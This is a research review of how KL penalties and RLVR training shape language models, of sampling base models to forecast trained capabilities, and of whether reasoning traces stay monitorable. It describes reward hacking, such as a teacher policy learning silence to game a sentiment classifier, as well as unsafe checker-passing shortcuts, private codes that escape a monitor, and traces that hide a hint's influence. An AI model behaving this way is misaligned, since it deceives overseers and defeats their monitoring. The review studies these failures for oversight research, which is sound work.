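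More training data helps very little. It rules out events that have now happened, but others always remain, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian imitators, so the researchers also ran an experiment. Mixtral, an open language model, played a student in a text conversation, and a second policy learned to play the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the teacher's reward. The researchers set a fixed cap on the teacher's total divergence from the base Mixtral model over each 256-token episode, which is stricter than the usual penalty.

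With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier scored its empty replies as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which fit more empty replies into the episode. It used most of its budget at the start, because the base model assigns a higher probability to empty turns once a transcript contains several of them. With 10 nats, the teacher showed the same behavior less completely. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the base model's to the 10-nat teacher's 85% of the time.

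A budget of 10 nats should roughly limit the teacher to behavior that the base model would show once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's worries with silence. If they are right, the policy stayed within 10 nats of the base model but moved further than that from how people actually talk. When they ran longer episodes with the same total budget, the divergence per token fell, but the teacher was silent for at least as large a share of the time. They concluded that developers should watch the total divergence, not the average per token.

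The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. According to the theory, reward-seeking behavior is simple because it seeks reward, whereas silence happened to be simple for other reasons. A sentiment score is also a much worse guide to good teaching than an answer key is to good mathematics. But a flaw in an answer checker could have the same effect as the classifier's tolerance of silence, and the finding about the KL penalty would still apply. A strange habit adds little to the penalty if the reference model readily continues it once it has begun.

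Cohen and colleagues proposed an imitator that takes the most pessimistic plausible view of what people would do and asks for help when its plausible explanations predict different behavior. A model that stayed close to this imitator would provably be at least as close to the people being imitated. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

### When the errors in the reward are very large

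Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty can make up for a reward that is sometimes wrong. They split the reward into true usefulness and error, and found that the answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a huge error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, the penalty can fail completely. Suppose one output in a billion receives a mistaken reward of a million. A policy that produces such outputs once in 100,000 tries raises its average reward by 10, and its divergence from the reference is less than 0.0001 nats. By producing ever rarer and larger errors, a policy can raise its average reward without limit while its divergence shrinks towards zero and its answers are otherwise no better than the reference model's.

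Basic RLVR avoids this failure because its reward can't exceed 1, so a policy that cheats once in 100,000 tries raises its average reward by at most 0.00001. The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also seemed to have light tails. The researchers searched for strings that one of the models scored too highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13 nats, but its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03.

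The danger could return as developers train agents on open-ended work. The paper's example is an agent that trades shares for profit. Financial returns have heavy tails, and capping the reward would teach the agent to ignore the gains and losses that matter most. Even light-tailed errors may not be safe, because the proof that they are harmless assumes they are unrelated to true usefulness, and the researchers thought that assumption was probably false in practice.

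### Bounds on how far safety can drift

A more hopeful analysis came from researchers at Amazon's cloud division and Duke University. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, asked whether RLVR on mathematics or code would weaken a model's refusal to help with harmful requests. They modeled an answer as a choice among a limited number of "paths", each with a fixed chance of success and a fixed chance of being safe. At the optimum of the penalized objective, training multiplies the weight of each path by w = exp(chance of success / β) and then normalizes. The change in the average safety score is therefore at most

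|covariance of safety and w| / average of w

with both taken over the reference model's paths. If a path's safety has no statistical relation to its success, the covariance is zero and safety does not change at all. If the two are related, the researchers offer a worst-case bound, the square root of another measure of distance between the trained and reference models, the chi-squared divergence.

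The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that safety and success are unrelated. A model might take an unsafe shortcut that always passes the check in 1% of its attempts, while its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. With β = 0.1, the shortcut's weight grows by a factor of exp(10) and the honest path's by a factor of exp(2). The trained model would then take the shortcut about 97% of the time.

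The worst-case bound doesn't help much in such cases. When training raises a success rate from p to nearly 100%, the bound is about the square root of (1 − p)/p. This is more than 1 if p is below 50%, and a safety score that runs from 0 to 1 can't change by more than 1 anyway. The bound is therefore informative only for problems the model could already solve more than half the time.

The theory also treats each prompt separately. A mathematics checker gives no reward to any answer to a request for a bomb recipe, so the optimum doesn't change the model's response to that request. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, and training on one kind of task can change its behavior on another, as happened with the models trained to write insecure code. The penalty doesn't account for this, because training measures the divergence only on the training prompts.

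The experiments were more encouraging than these weaknesses suggest. Cho and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on about 1,400 harmful prompts. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, the average score fell by 0.019, which is indistinguishable from no change. Two models that other teams had trained to imitate worked solutions became 0.83 points more harmful, and the share of their answers that a classifier judged harmful rose by about 25 percentage points.

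The average obscures changes in both directions. On the largest set of prompts, harmful answers from the 32-billion-parameter model rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after RLVR, while those from a mathematics model, which had little safe behavior to lose, fell from 62.6% to 38%. The training used coefficients of 0.001 or less, so small that the bounds would have permitted almost any change, so something other than the penalty must have kept most of these models close to where they started.

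### Why training may stay close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal offer an explanation in *RL's Razor* (2025). They trained some models with reinforcement learning and no KL term on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained others to imitate example answers. The two methods could reach similar scores on the new task, but the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier skills, while those trained by imitation lost many of theirs.

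The difference seems to come from whose answers a model learns from. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so each update only changes the probability of answers it was already fairly likely to give. Imitation can move it towards text it would never have written. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues tried a version of reinforcement learning that used only correct answers, and it behaved much like the full method. An imitation method that used both good and bad examples from other sources behaved like ordinary imitation.

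They also proved that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under idealized conditions, training without a penalty converges to the perfectly successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the network can represent it, this policy is the starting model with its failures removed, and the penalized optimum approaches the same policy as β shrinks to zero. In theory, then, RLVR without a penalty is pure sharpening and preserves the mix of correct answers.

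The closest successful policy can still be far from the starting model. The distance is log(1/p) nats, where p is the starting success rate, so it is 6.9 nats for a problem the model solved once in a thousand tries and 27.6 for one it solved once in a trillion. The theorem also assumes a well-behaved family of policies that real networks don't form, and the researchers had not tested their findings at the scale of frontier models. They measured whether the models kept their scores on standard benchmarks, which a model could do while its written reasoning became much harder to follow.

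### Dropping the penalty and moving the reference

Many developers have stopped using the penalty. Two popular revisions of GRPO from 2025, DAPO and Dr. GRPO, leave it out. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for much longer training runs, keeps it but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model in training. (The next section covers what ProRL gained.)

Each time the current model replaces the reference, the next stage of training can multiply the odds of success by exp(1/β) again. At the optimum, two stages at β = 0.1 therefore have the same effect as one stage at β = 0.05. With β = 0.1, a problem that the original model solved once in a million tries reaches a 2% success rate after the first stage and 99.8% after the second. A one-in-a-trillion problem takes three stages to reach about 91%. Each replacement also means that the penalty no longer counts earlier drift. If the model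 has picked up an odd habit by then, the new reference has it too, so keeping it incurs no penalty.

Comparisons from 2026 mostly explain why developers make these choices. In *ARMOR*, Huang and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that had been trained with DAPO until just before its scores on unseen problems began to fall. They continued training it with different KL penalties, using that version as the reference. Coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A coefficient of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance quickly got worse.

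The same experiment shows how real training differs from the theoretical optimum. A higher penalty sharply reduced the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference, which is the direction the standard penalty uses, but reduced the reverse divergence much more slowly. The reverse divergence is large when the trained model has stopped producing outputs that the reference often produces. If the reference has 100 equally common ways to solve a problem and the trained model keeps only one, the standard divergence is just 4.6 nats, however long the solutions are and whether the remaining method is the clearest or the most obscure. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the reverse divergence was the best predictor of forgotten skills, although in their small test network the standard direction was almost as good.

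*ARMOR*'s remedy is to drop the penalty and add a correct answer from the reference model to every group of answers the model learns from. Together with some other changes to the objective, this raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 37% to 43%. Updating the reference model periodically worked better than leaving it fixed.

Other teams found that the penalty hindered reasoning. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026), which trains models to choose among styles of reasoning, reports that removing the penalty raised average scores by 2.4 points on one small model and 1.9 on another. *KairosVL* (2026) trained a model to interpret time-series charts and got its best results by using the penalty while the model learned to perceive patterns and removing it while the model learned to reason about them. The penalty had a clearer benefit in *When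 Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), where a coefficient of 0.005 slowed a model's collapse. But that model's reward was its own confidence, with no outside check on its answers.

These studies judged the penalty mainly by test scores and training stability. Jiao and colleagues also measured how well the starting model could predict each token of the trained model's reasoning, which is closer to what overseers care about. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 made no useful difference. A coefficient of 0.1 reduced the starting model's average surprisal from 0.129 to 0.114 nats per token, but the trained model's chance of solving a problem in four attempts fell from 55.6% to 50.2%.

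The researchers also tested the run without the added penalty after 120 training steps instead of 200. Its traces were just as predictable as the heavily penalized model's, and it solved 53.1% of the problems, compared with 50.2% for the penalized model. That difference is within the margin of error, but the result suggests that the strong penalty did no more than stopping early would have done. Hubinger and colleagues noted in 2023 that explicit penalties in RLHF often change little compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. Jiao's team got a better balance of predictability and accuracy by having the starting model write about half the words in each training attempt, which gave the trained model an incentive to stay easy to follow.

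### When expansion is the aim

If reinforcement learning only needs to sharpen, a developer can use a substantial KL penalty. A β of 0.1 permits nearly all the improvement available on problems the model already solves once in a thousand tries. It also keeps the optimum within 10 nats of the reference model, because the reward can rise by at most 1 and each nat of divergence subtracts 0.1 from the objective. That bound meaningfully limits how unfamiliar the trained model can become, but developers cannot tell from it which inherited behaviors the checker will favor or whether the reference is a faithful model of people.

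Expansion removes that option. To give a one-in-a-trillion solution even odds of appearing, β has to fall to about 0.036. Any other behavior that passes the checker and starts out equally rare can then reach even odds too. The penalty applies equally to an original proof in clear English and an exploit nobody would have thought to look for, if both are equally unlikely under the reference model. A developer who wants the proof therefore has to weaken the penalty on both.

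Even a loose penalty rules some things out. Suppose a model wrote 1,000 tokens in a private code, and the reference gave each of them a one-in-a-thousand chance. The divergence would be about 6,900 nats. Even at β = 0.001 the penalty would be 6.9, far more than the reward for any right answer. The penalty is much weaker against strange output that the reference is likely to continue once it has started, like the silence in Cohen's experiment. Switching from English to Chinese in the middle of a trace also adds little to the penalty, because a bilingual reference gives more Chinese a high probability after the first few words. And if developers keep replacing the reference, a private code can develop in small steps, each with only a small penalty relative to the most recent reference.

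Developers who want new abilities and readable reasoning therefore can't rely on a general penalty for moving away from the base model. They would do better to train for the property they want, as Jiao's team did with shared writing and DeepSeek did with a reward for consistent language. The divergence is still worth measuring, provided that developers sum it over whole traces, compute it in both directions and use the original base model as the reference, even if training has switched to another.

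## Sampling the base model to predict what the trained model can do

Many developers train with a weak KL penalty or none, so evaluators can't rely on the penalty to keep a trained model's abilities close to those of its base model. They could instead sample the base model many times and list every task it solves at least once. If reinforcement learning only sharpens, the trained model should solve only tasks on that list.

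### Base models that caught up

Yue and colleagues ran the best-known test of this prediction. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They compared each with a version trained by RLVR on six benchmarks, ranging from school word problems to AIME 2024. They also ran tests on programming and on mathematics problems with images, starting from models that already had some fine-tuning. They usually allowed up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

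The trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than the trained model at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, two models trained specifically for contests like AIME were nearly 30% ahead of their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with more attempts.

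The results for individual problems are more useful to a forecaster. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model 20, including one that the starting model had missed. A forecaster who listed the problems each starting model solved would therefore have missed only one that the trained models solved.

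But the list would have been a poor guide to typical performance. On a held-out set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 10.2% on one attempt and 69.1% within 256 attempts. After 450 training steps, the trained model solved 28.3% on one attempt, so it was still unreliable on most of the problems that the base model could occasionally solve. The six training algorithms that the researchers compared all gave similar results.

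Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model was already likely to write the trained model's solutions. They drew 16 solutions from each model for two AIME problems and measured the base model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token, so it is lower for text to which a model assigns higher probability. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's solutions fell in the lower part of the range for its own solutions, so the trained model was writing the kind of text the base model tended to write.

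Two problems are a small sample, and perplexity averages over tokens, so it can be low even when one necessary token is very unlikely. Suppose a 1,000-token solution depends on one token to which the base model gives a one-in-a-million chance. That token raises the solution's perplexity by only about 1.4%, but the base model would almost never write the solution.

Correct answers can also be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, then read the successful solutions to the hardest ones left. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. On the hardest school word problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and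 23 of 25. Guesswork almost never produces a program that passes a full set of tests, and the programming results followed the same pattern as the mathematics.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared the starting and trained models problem by problem, because a total score can stay the same while a model gains some problems and loses others. They allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 1,024 or 2,048 at each problem in science, programming, logic and factual recall. In the table, "gained" means that only the trained model solved the problem, and "lost" means that only the starting model did.

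| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL version 1, 1.5 billion parameters | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL version 2, 1.5 billion | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
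| OLMo 2, 1 billion (mathematics only, 256 attempts) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

In the first six rows, a list made from the starting model would have missed at most 2% of the problems that the trained model solved. For OLMo, a weaker model tested with far fewer attempts, the list would have missed almost 10%.

At the ideal optimum under the KL penalty, the model could still solve every problem the starting model could, but in practice losses can accumulate. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through a training run and compared it with the starting model. After 30 steps, it had gained the ability to solve 13 Olympiad-level problems and lost the ability to solve 22. After 300 steps, it had gained 5 and lost 61.

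Some of these changes are sampling luck. If two identical models each solved a problom once in 8,192 attempts on average, sampling each one 8,192 times would produce a success for only one of them about 47% of the time. But this kind of luck should produce about as many gains as losses. Lucky guesses may explain part of the imbalance, because training makes a model's final answers less varied. For ProRL, the entropy of the final answers, a measure of how widely they are spread, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The starting model therefore gives a wider range of answers and has more chances to reach the right one through bad reasoning.

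Reinforcement learning can also help a model solve more problems without introducing unfamiliar reasoning. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined problems that released models solved after reinforcement learning and for which their starting models had completed a solution but got it wrong. Two AI readers looked for a principle or method that appeared in one model's solution and not in the other's. They found one in an estimated 46% of the trained models' solutions and 50% of the starting models'. This reading was not blind, so one of the paper's authors checked a sample without knowing which model had written each solution, and confirmed 10 of 26 claimed new steps for the trained models and 9 of 19 for the starting models. The sample is too small to exclude a moderate difference, but it gives no sign that the trained models solved these problems by using ideas the starting models lacked.

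### Tasks the starting model seems unable to do

ProRL argued that long training can substantially expand a model's reasoning in areas where the starting model is weak. Wu and colleagues tested this on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, focusing on those ProRL had described as hard for the starting model.

Some of these puzzles are mostly cases of sharpening when the starting model gets thousands of attempts, which takes a lot of compute but is feasible, though they look like clear cases of expansion when it gets only a few. In one, the model had to color a network of 20 points so that no two connected points shared a color. The starting model's success rate rounded to zero at one attempt and at two, but it solved 41% of the puzzles within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096. ProRL solved 88% on its first attempt and all of them within eight. On a set of dice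 puzzles, the starting model solved none within four attempts and all of them within 8,192, while ProRL needed at most 32.

The gap remained on other puzzles. In Boxnet, which involves planning how to move boxes, ProRL solved 49% within 16,384 attempts and the starting model solved 35%. Both models were still improving slowly, so more attempts might have narrowed the gap, but few evaluators could run that many.

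The starting model seemed weaker than it was partly because it often wrote correct answers in a form that the checker rejected, such as a fraction in typesetting code or a row of digits without spaces. ProRL, which had trained on Reasoning Gym tasks, generally used the expected form. Wu's team clarified the instructions and cleaned up the answers before comparing the models. Evaluators who skip these steps may mistake a formatting problem for a missing ability and wrongly conclude that training created the ability.

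*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a larger change, on tasks where the starting model's measured pass@k was zero. An answer counted as correct only if it passed every test, so ordinary RLVR had no successes to reinforce. Training therefore began by rewarding the share of tests each answer passed. After this warm-up, fewer than 1% of answers passed every test. Training then rewarded only answers that passed them all, and the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising suddenly. By the end, the trained model's pass@k was nearly 100 percentage points above the starting model's.

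An evaluator who recorded only complete successes would have predicted that the model could not do these tasks. Partial scores would have given some warning, because the warm-up could work only if some answers passed more tests than others. The same applies to dangerous tasks. If a base model never completes a cyberattack but often completes several of its stages, evaluators should not treat its overall score of zero as a limit on what the trained model can do.

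### How better steps can look like a new ability

Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. If the steps succeed independently, the model completes the task with probability 0.3^10, or about 6 times in a million. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, that probability rises to 0.9^10, or about 35%.

The model could already do every step, but most evaluators would see the completed task as a new ability. If they drew 8,192 samples from the base model, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing a success, so they would probably call the change expansion. Someone who drew 500,000 samples would have about a 95% chance and could call the same change sharpening.

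Training on each step separately can bridge this gap, because in a group of 16 attempts at one step, at least one would succeed 99.7% of the time.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this mechanism on four artificial symbol systems, including an encoded number line and a simplified Enigma machine. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on single operations only, then tested them on 800 problems that chained two to five operations. Of the problems that a model had failed on all 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. The success rate on a chained problem correlated with the product of the success rates for its steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

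The researchers describe the result as a new capability, but 128 failures only rule out success rates above about 2.3%. In their illustration, training raises the success rate of each of five steps from 30% to 70%, which raises the success rate for the whole chain from 0.24% to 17%. At 0.24%, 128 attempts would include at least one success about 27% of the time, and 1,000 attempts would about 91% of the time. Some of the abilities they classed as new might therefore have shown up in a larger sample from the original model.

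Evaluators can use the same arithmetic to make a better forecast. A hundred attempts at each step would be enough to show that a model succeeds roughly 30% of the time, and they could then calculate how often it would complete the task if training made the steps more reliable. This takes far less compute than waiting for a complete success. However, evaluators need to know what the steps are, and a model that learns to correct itself can do better than calculated. If the model in the ten-step example could recognize a wrong step and make up to three attempts at each one, it would complete the task about 1.5% of the time with no improvement in its first attempts.

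A base model may also lack the ability to combine steps. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on problems that combined several calculations in a finite field, a number system with a finite number of elements. When the models had first learned from worked examples with two parts, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning did not improve the models' performance, even though they could do the individual calculations. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had.

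*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar limit in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often scored above 69% on each skill, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required combining two skills. On problems that needed a different strategy from the one the models had practiced, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

By contrast, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models could combine familiar parts in new ways. They studied Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models solved games with more numbers than they had practiced on and used arrangements of operations that they had not seen in training. The models learned shallow, balanced arrangements before deep, lopsided ones, and remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.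 A pass@k score would miss this novelty because it doesn't show which arrangements a model has learned.

One way to reconcile these results is to treat joining the parts as another step in the chain. If a model can almost never carry a result from one part to the next, it will almost always fail the whole task, however good it becomes at the parts. Evaluators who forecast from separate skills should therefore also test whether the base model can combine two of them.

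### When training includes a teacher

Reinforcement learning alone trains a model only on its own attempts, but a developer can also train it on solutions from elsewhere. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, did both with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they sampled each model 256 times per training problem to find problems that it could barely solve or just failed to solve. A teacher model wrote worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, and the model learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then continued on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current level.

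The researchers tested the models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. On average, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. In 538 cases across the five models, the starting model failed a problem on every attempt. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of these, but they could no longer solve 38 problems that they had solved before.

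A list based on the starting models would have missed all 226. But they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning alone can expand what a model can do, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. Some of the starting scores also look too low. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved no AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, an older 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same kind averaged 31% on a single attempt. A tight limit on answer length or a strict answer format could explain the difference. If so, some of the gains might come from learning to finish within the limit or to present an answer correctly.

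Other comparisons also suggest that imitation can take a model beyond its earlier limits. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same dataset, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning, and allowed 256 attempts per problem. After imitation training, the model solved 49 Olympiad-level problems that it hadn't solved before and failed 25 that it had. After reinforcement learning, it solved 25 new problems and failed 61 that it had solved before. Yue and colleagues compared the same starting model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, which did clearly better at every number of attempts.

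In the table of gains and losses, ProRL and several of the other trained models started from models that had already imitated DeepSeek-R1, itself a product of reinforcement learning. For these models, the table therefore shows how little a further round of reinforcement learning added, and does not compare them with models fresh from pretraining. Evaluators who want an upper limit for a training process with several stages need to sample again after every stage that uses a teacher.

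### What the forecast costs and what distorts it

Sampling the base model gives a fairly good upper limit on what the trained model can do when the base model is already competent, the training uses only reinforcement learning, and a reliable program can check short, self-contained answers. Even then, an error rate of 2% across ordinary exam problems may be too high for safety purposes, because accurate predictions on 2,000 mathematics problems don't make up for failing to predict that the model can carry out one serious cyberattack.

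Sampling quickly gets more expensive as the behavior gets rarer. To rule out a success rate above r with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 3/r attempts without a success. That is 3,000 attempts for a rate of one in a thousand and 3 million for one in a million. ProRL's starting model wrote about 10,000 tokens per answer, so 8,192 attempts at one problem would take about 85 million tokens, or about $850 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. An attempt at a long agent task, in which the model uses software for hours, could cost far more and might need a person to judge the result.

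Evaluators also need to decide how many attempts to assume the trained model will get. Someone using it to find a security flaw might try a thousand times, so a success rate of one in a thousand could matter. If training had made success a thousand times as likely, the base model's rate would have been one in a million. Evaluators would need to sample the base model 3 million times to rule out that rate beforehand, which is 3,000 times as many attempts as the user makes.

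The base and trained models can use different amounts of computation for the same number of attempts. In the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO wrote 4,989 tokens per answer on average, while its base model wrote 1,426. For the same number of tokens, the base model could have made three and a half times as many attempts. Training made ProRL's answers shorter than its starting model's, so a test with a strict length limit would favor ProRL by cutting off more of the starting model's answers.

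Contaminated tests can distort the forecast in either direction. If the pretraining data included a test problem and its answer, the base model may sometimes recall the answer without being able to solve the problem. The trained model's success then looks like sharpening even if training taught it to work out the answer. If the reinforcement learning tasks resemble the test, as with ProRL and Reasoning Gym, improvement from practicing the test's puzzles and format can look like a broader gain in ability. Yue and colleagues reduced the first risk by using programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, and Wang and colleagues did so by inventing the systems their models had to learn.

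### The missing comparison at frontier scale

The models in these experiments had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. A preliminary comparison in 2025 found the same pattern in Magistral Medium, a larger model that Mistral had trained from an earlier model using only reinforcement learning. Frontier models have since proved conjectures that had been open for decades, but no developer appears to have published a test of whether the base models could have found those proofs in a feasible number of attempts.

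We can't tell from the results on small models what such a test would show. A stronger base model succeeds at more tasks, so its list should be longer and leave less room for gains. That may be why the two 14-billion-parameter models in the table gained so few problems. But frontier training can also include partial rewards, solutions from other models and long tasks with many steps, and those are the conditions in which a list from the starting model misses the most.

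Developers could run the comparison themselves, because they keep their base models and can use a computer to check proofs written in formal languages. They could have the base model attempt a theorem thousands of times, along with each of the smaller results the proof depends on. If it proved the smaller results but never the whole theorem, training had probably made existing skills reliable enough to combine. If it also failed on the smaller results, despite good prompts and no problems with format or length, that would be stronger evidence of expansion than any of the small-model experiments provide.

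## Training experiments on whether reasoning stays readable and informative

Researchers train open models, save copies during training and test each copy's reasoning traces to see whether an overseer can still learn anything from them. Comparing a base model's answers with a trained model's doesn't show this. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different properties of a trace.

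### Readable, informative and depended on

A trace is readable if a person can follow it. It is informative if a monitor can use it to predict something about the model's behavior. The answer depends on the trace if changing the trace would change the answer.

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes a note that a professor favors B. A model might argue for B without mentioning the note. Its reasoning trace would be readable but wouldn't help a monitor tell whether the note influenced its answer. If the model instead wrote "the professor says B, so I'll go with that", the monitor could tell, even if the model would have answered B without writing a trace. A trace in a private code could completely determine the answer and still be unreadable.

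It is hard to tell from reading a step whether the answer depended on it. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model finish its reasoning 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that rate by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model stopped twice to check for an error. The first check changed nothing, but the second found a wrong sign and raised the rate from about 52% to 94%. Language models did better than chance at identifying consequential steps by reading, but even the best scored only about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for this task did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on traces that ended in a right one.

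The same method shows that a prompt can make a trace irrelevant. On 100 ethical dilemmas, 58% of a small Qwen model's traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, that share fell to 15%, and the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time.

However, a model may need a step that isn't consequential in this sense. If it can reliably work out part of a calculation, writing that part down barely changes its chance of success, but it might fail if it had to skip that part.

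### Monitorability as a by-product of training

Several teams had noticed that monitorability often rises early in RLVR, although the reward does not target it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested how general this is in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, both of which already wrote long reasoning. They trained copies on mathematics, code, science, instruction following (where a program checks whether a response obeys stated constraints), or mixtures of these. They rewarded only correctness and format.

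To test the copies, they added a hint to each question that pointed to a wrong answer. The hint might be a professor's opinion, a piece of leaked grading code or an answer obtained by breaking into a system. A larger model then read each trace and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The team scored the results with a measure from OpenAI's monitorability evaluations:

score = adjusted detection rate × √(A × B)

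A is the share of answers without a hint that the monitor correctly doesn't flag, and B is the same share for answers where the model saw the hint but didn't follow it. The adjustment allows for wrong answers the model would have given anyway. If the model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 15% without, the hint accounts for three quarters of the hinted answers given with it. If a monitor flags 60% of those hinted answers, its adjusted rate is 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. If A and B are both 0.96, the final score is about 0.77.

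The gains depended heavily on the training data. These are averages over both models on tests of science, code and general knowledge:

| Training data | Best gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
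| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team took the best of several noisy measurements, which would tend to show a gain even if nothing had changed. The averages also hide some losses. Training Qwen3 on science made its traces slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code.

Performance and monitorability were only weakly correlated, and the sign of the correlation varied with the model and the subject. Training the smaller model only on instruction following made its traces more monitorable but its answers clearly worse. Even skill at following instructions was a poor predictor of monitorability among models that had not trained on such tasks. Adding a late stage of instruction-following training to models trained on everything else raised the best score from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model and from 0.54 to 0.64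 for Qwen3.

### Why the link to sharpening is weaker than it looks

Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains partly to sharpening. They measured entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token, and found that copies with lower entropy usually had more monitorable traces. On medical questions, the correlation for the smaller model was about −0.82. They suggest that a model's reasoning becomes easier for a monitor to read as the model settles on a narrower set of patterns. Consistent with this, the smaller model gained much less from training on hard problems, with an average score of 0.21 afterward, compared with 0.39 after easy ones. It rarely solved the hard problems, so training had few successes to reinforce.

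This is the most direct evidence that sharpening helps oversight, because the team measured entropy and monitorability in the same copies of the same models. But entropy usually falls as training goes on, so anything else that changes steadily during training would also correlate with monitorability. Low entropy also doesn't show that a model has sharpened in the sense that matters for prediction, because a model can become as certain of a newly learned method as of one its base model already used.

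The team's second finding is more worrying. These models use "attention" to weigh earlier tokens when they produce the next one. In the more monitorable copies, the reasoning and the answer both gave more weight to the prompt, but the answer tended to give less weight to the reasoning. Because the hints were in the prompt, a model that gave the prompt a lot of weight and mentioned whatever was in it could score well even if its answers hardly depended on its traces. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability".

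To check for this, the researchers changed the conclusion of a finished trace and looked at whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3, this measure rose and fell with the hint scores on most tasks, which is reassuring, but for the smaller model the agreement was inconsistent.

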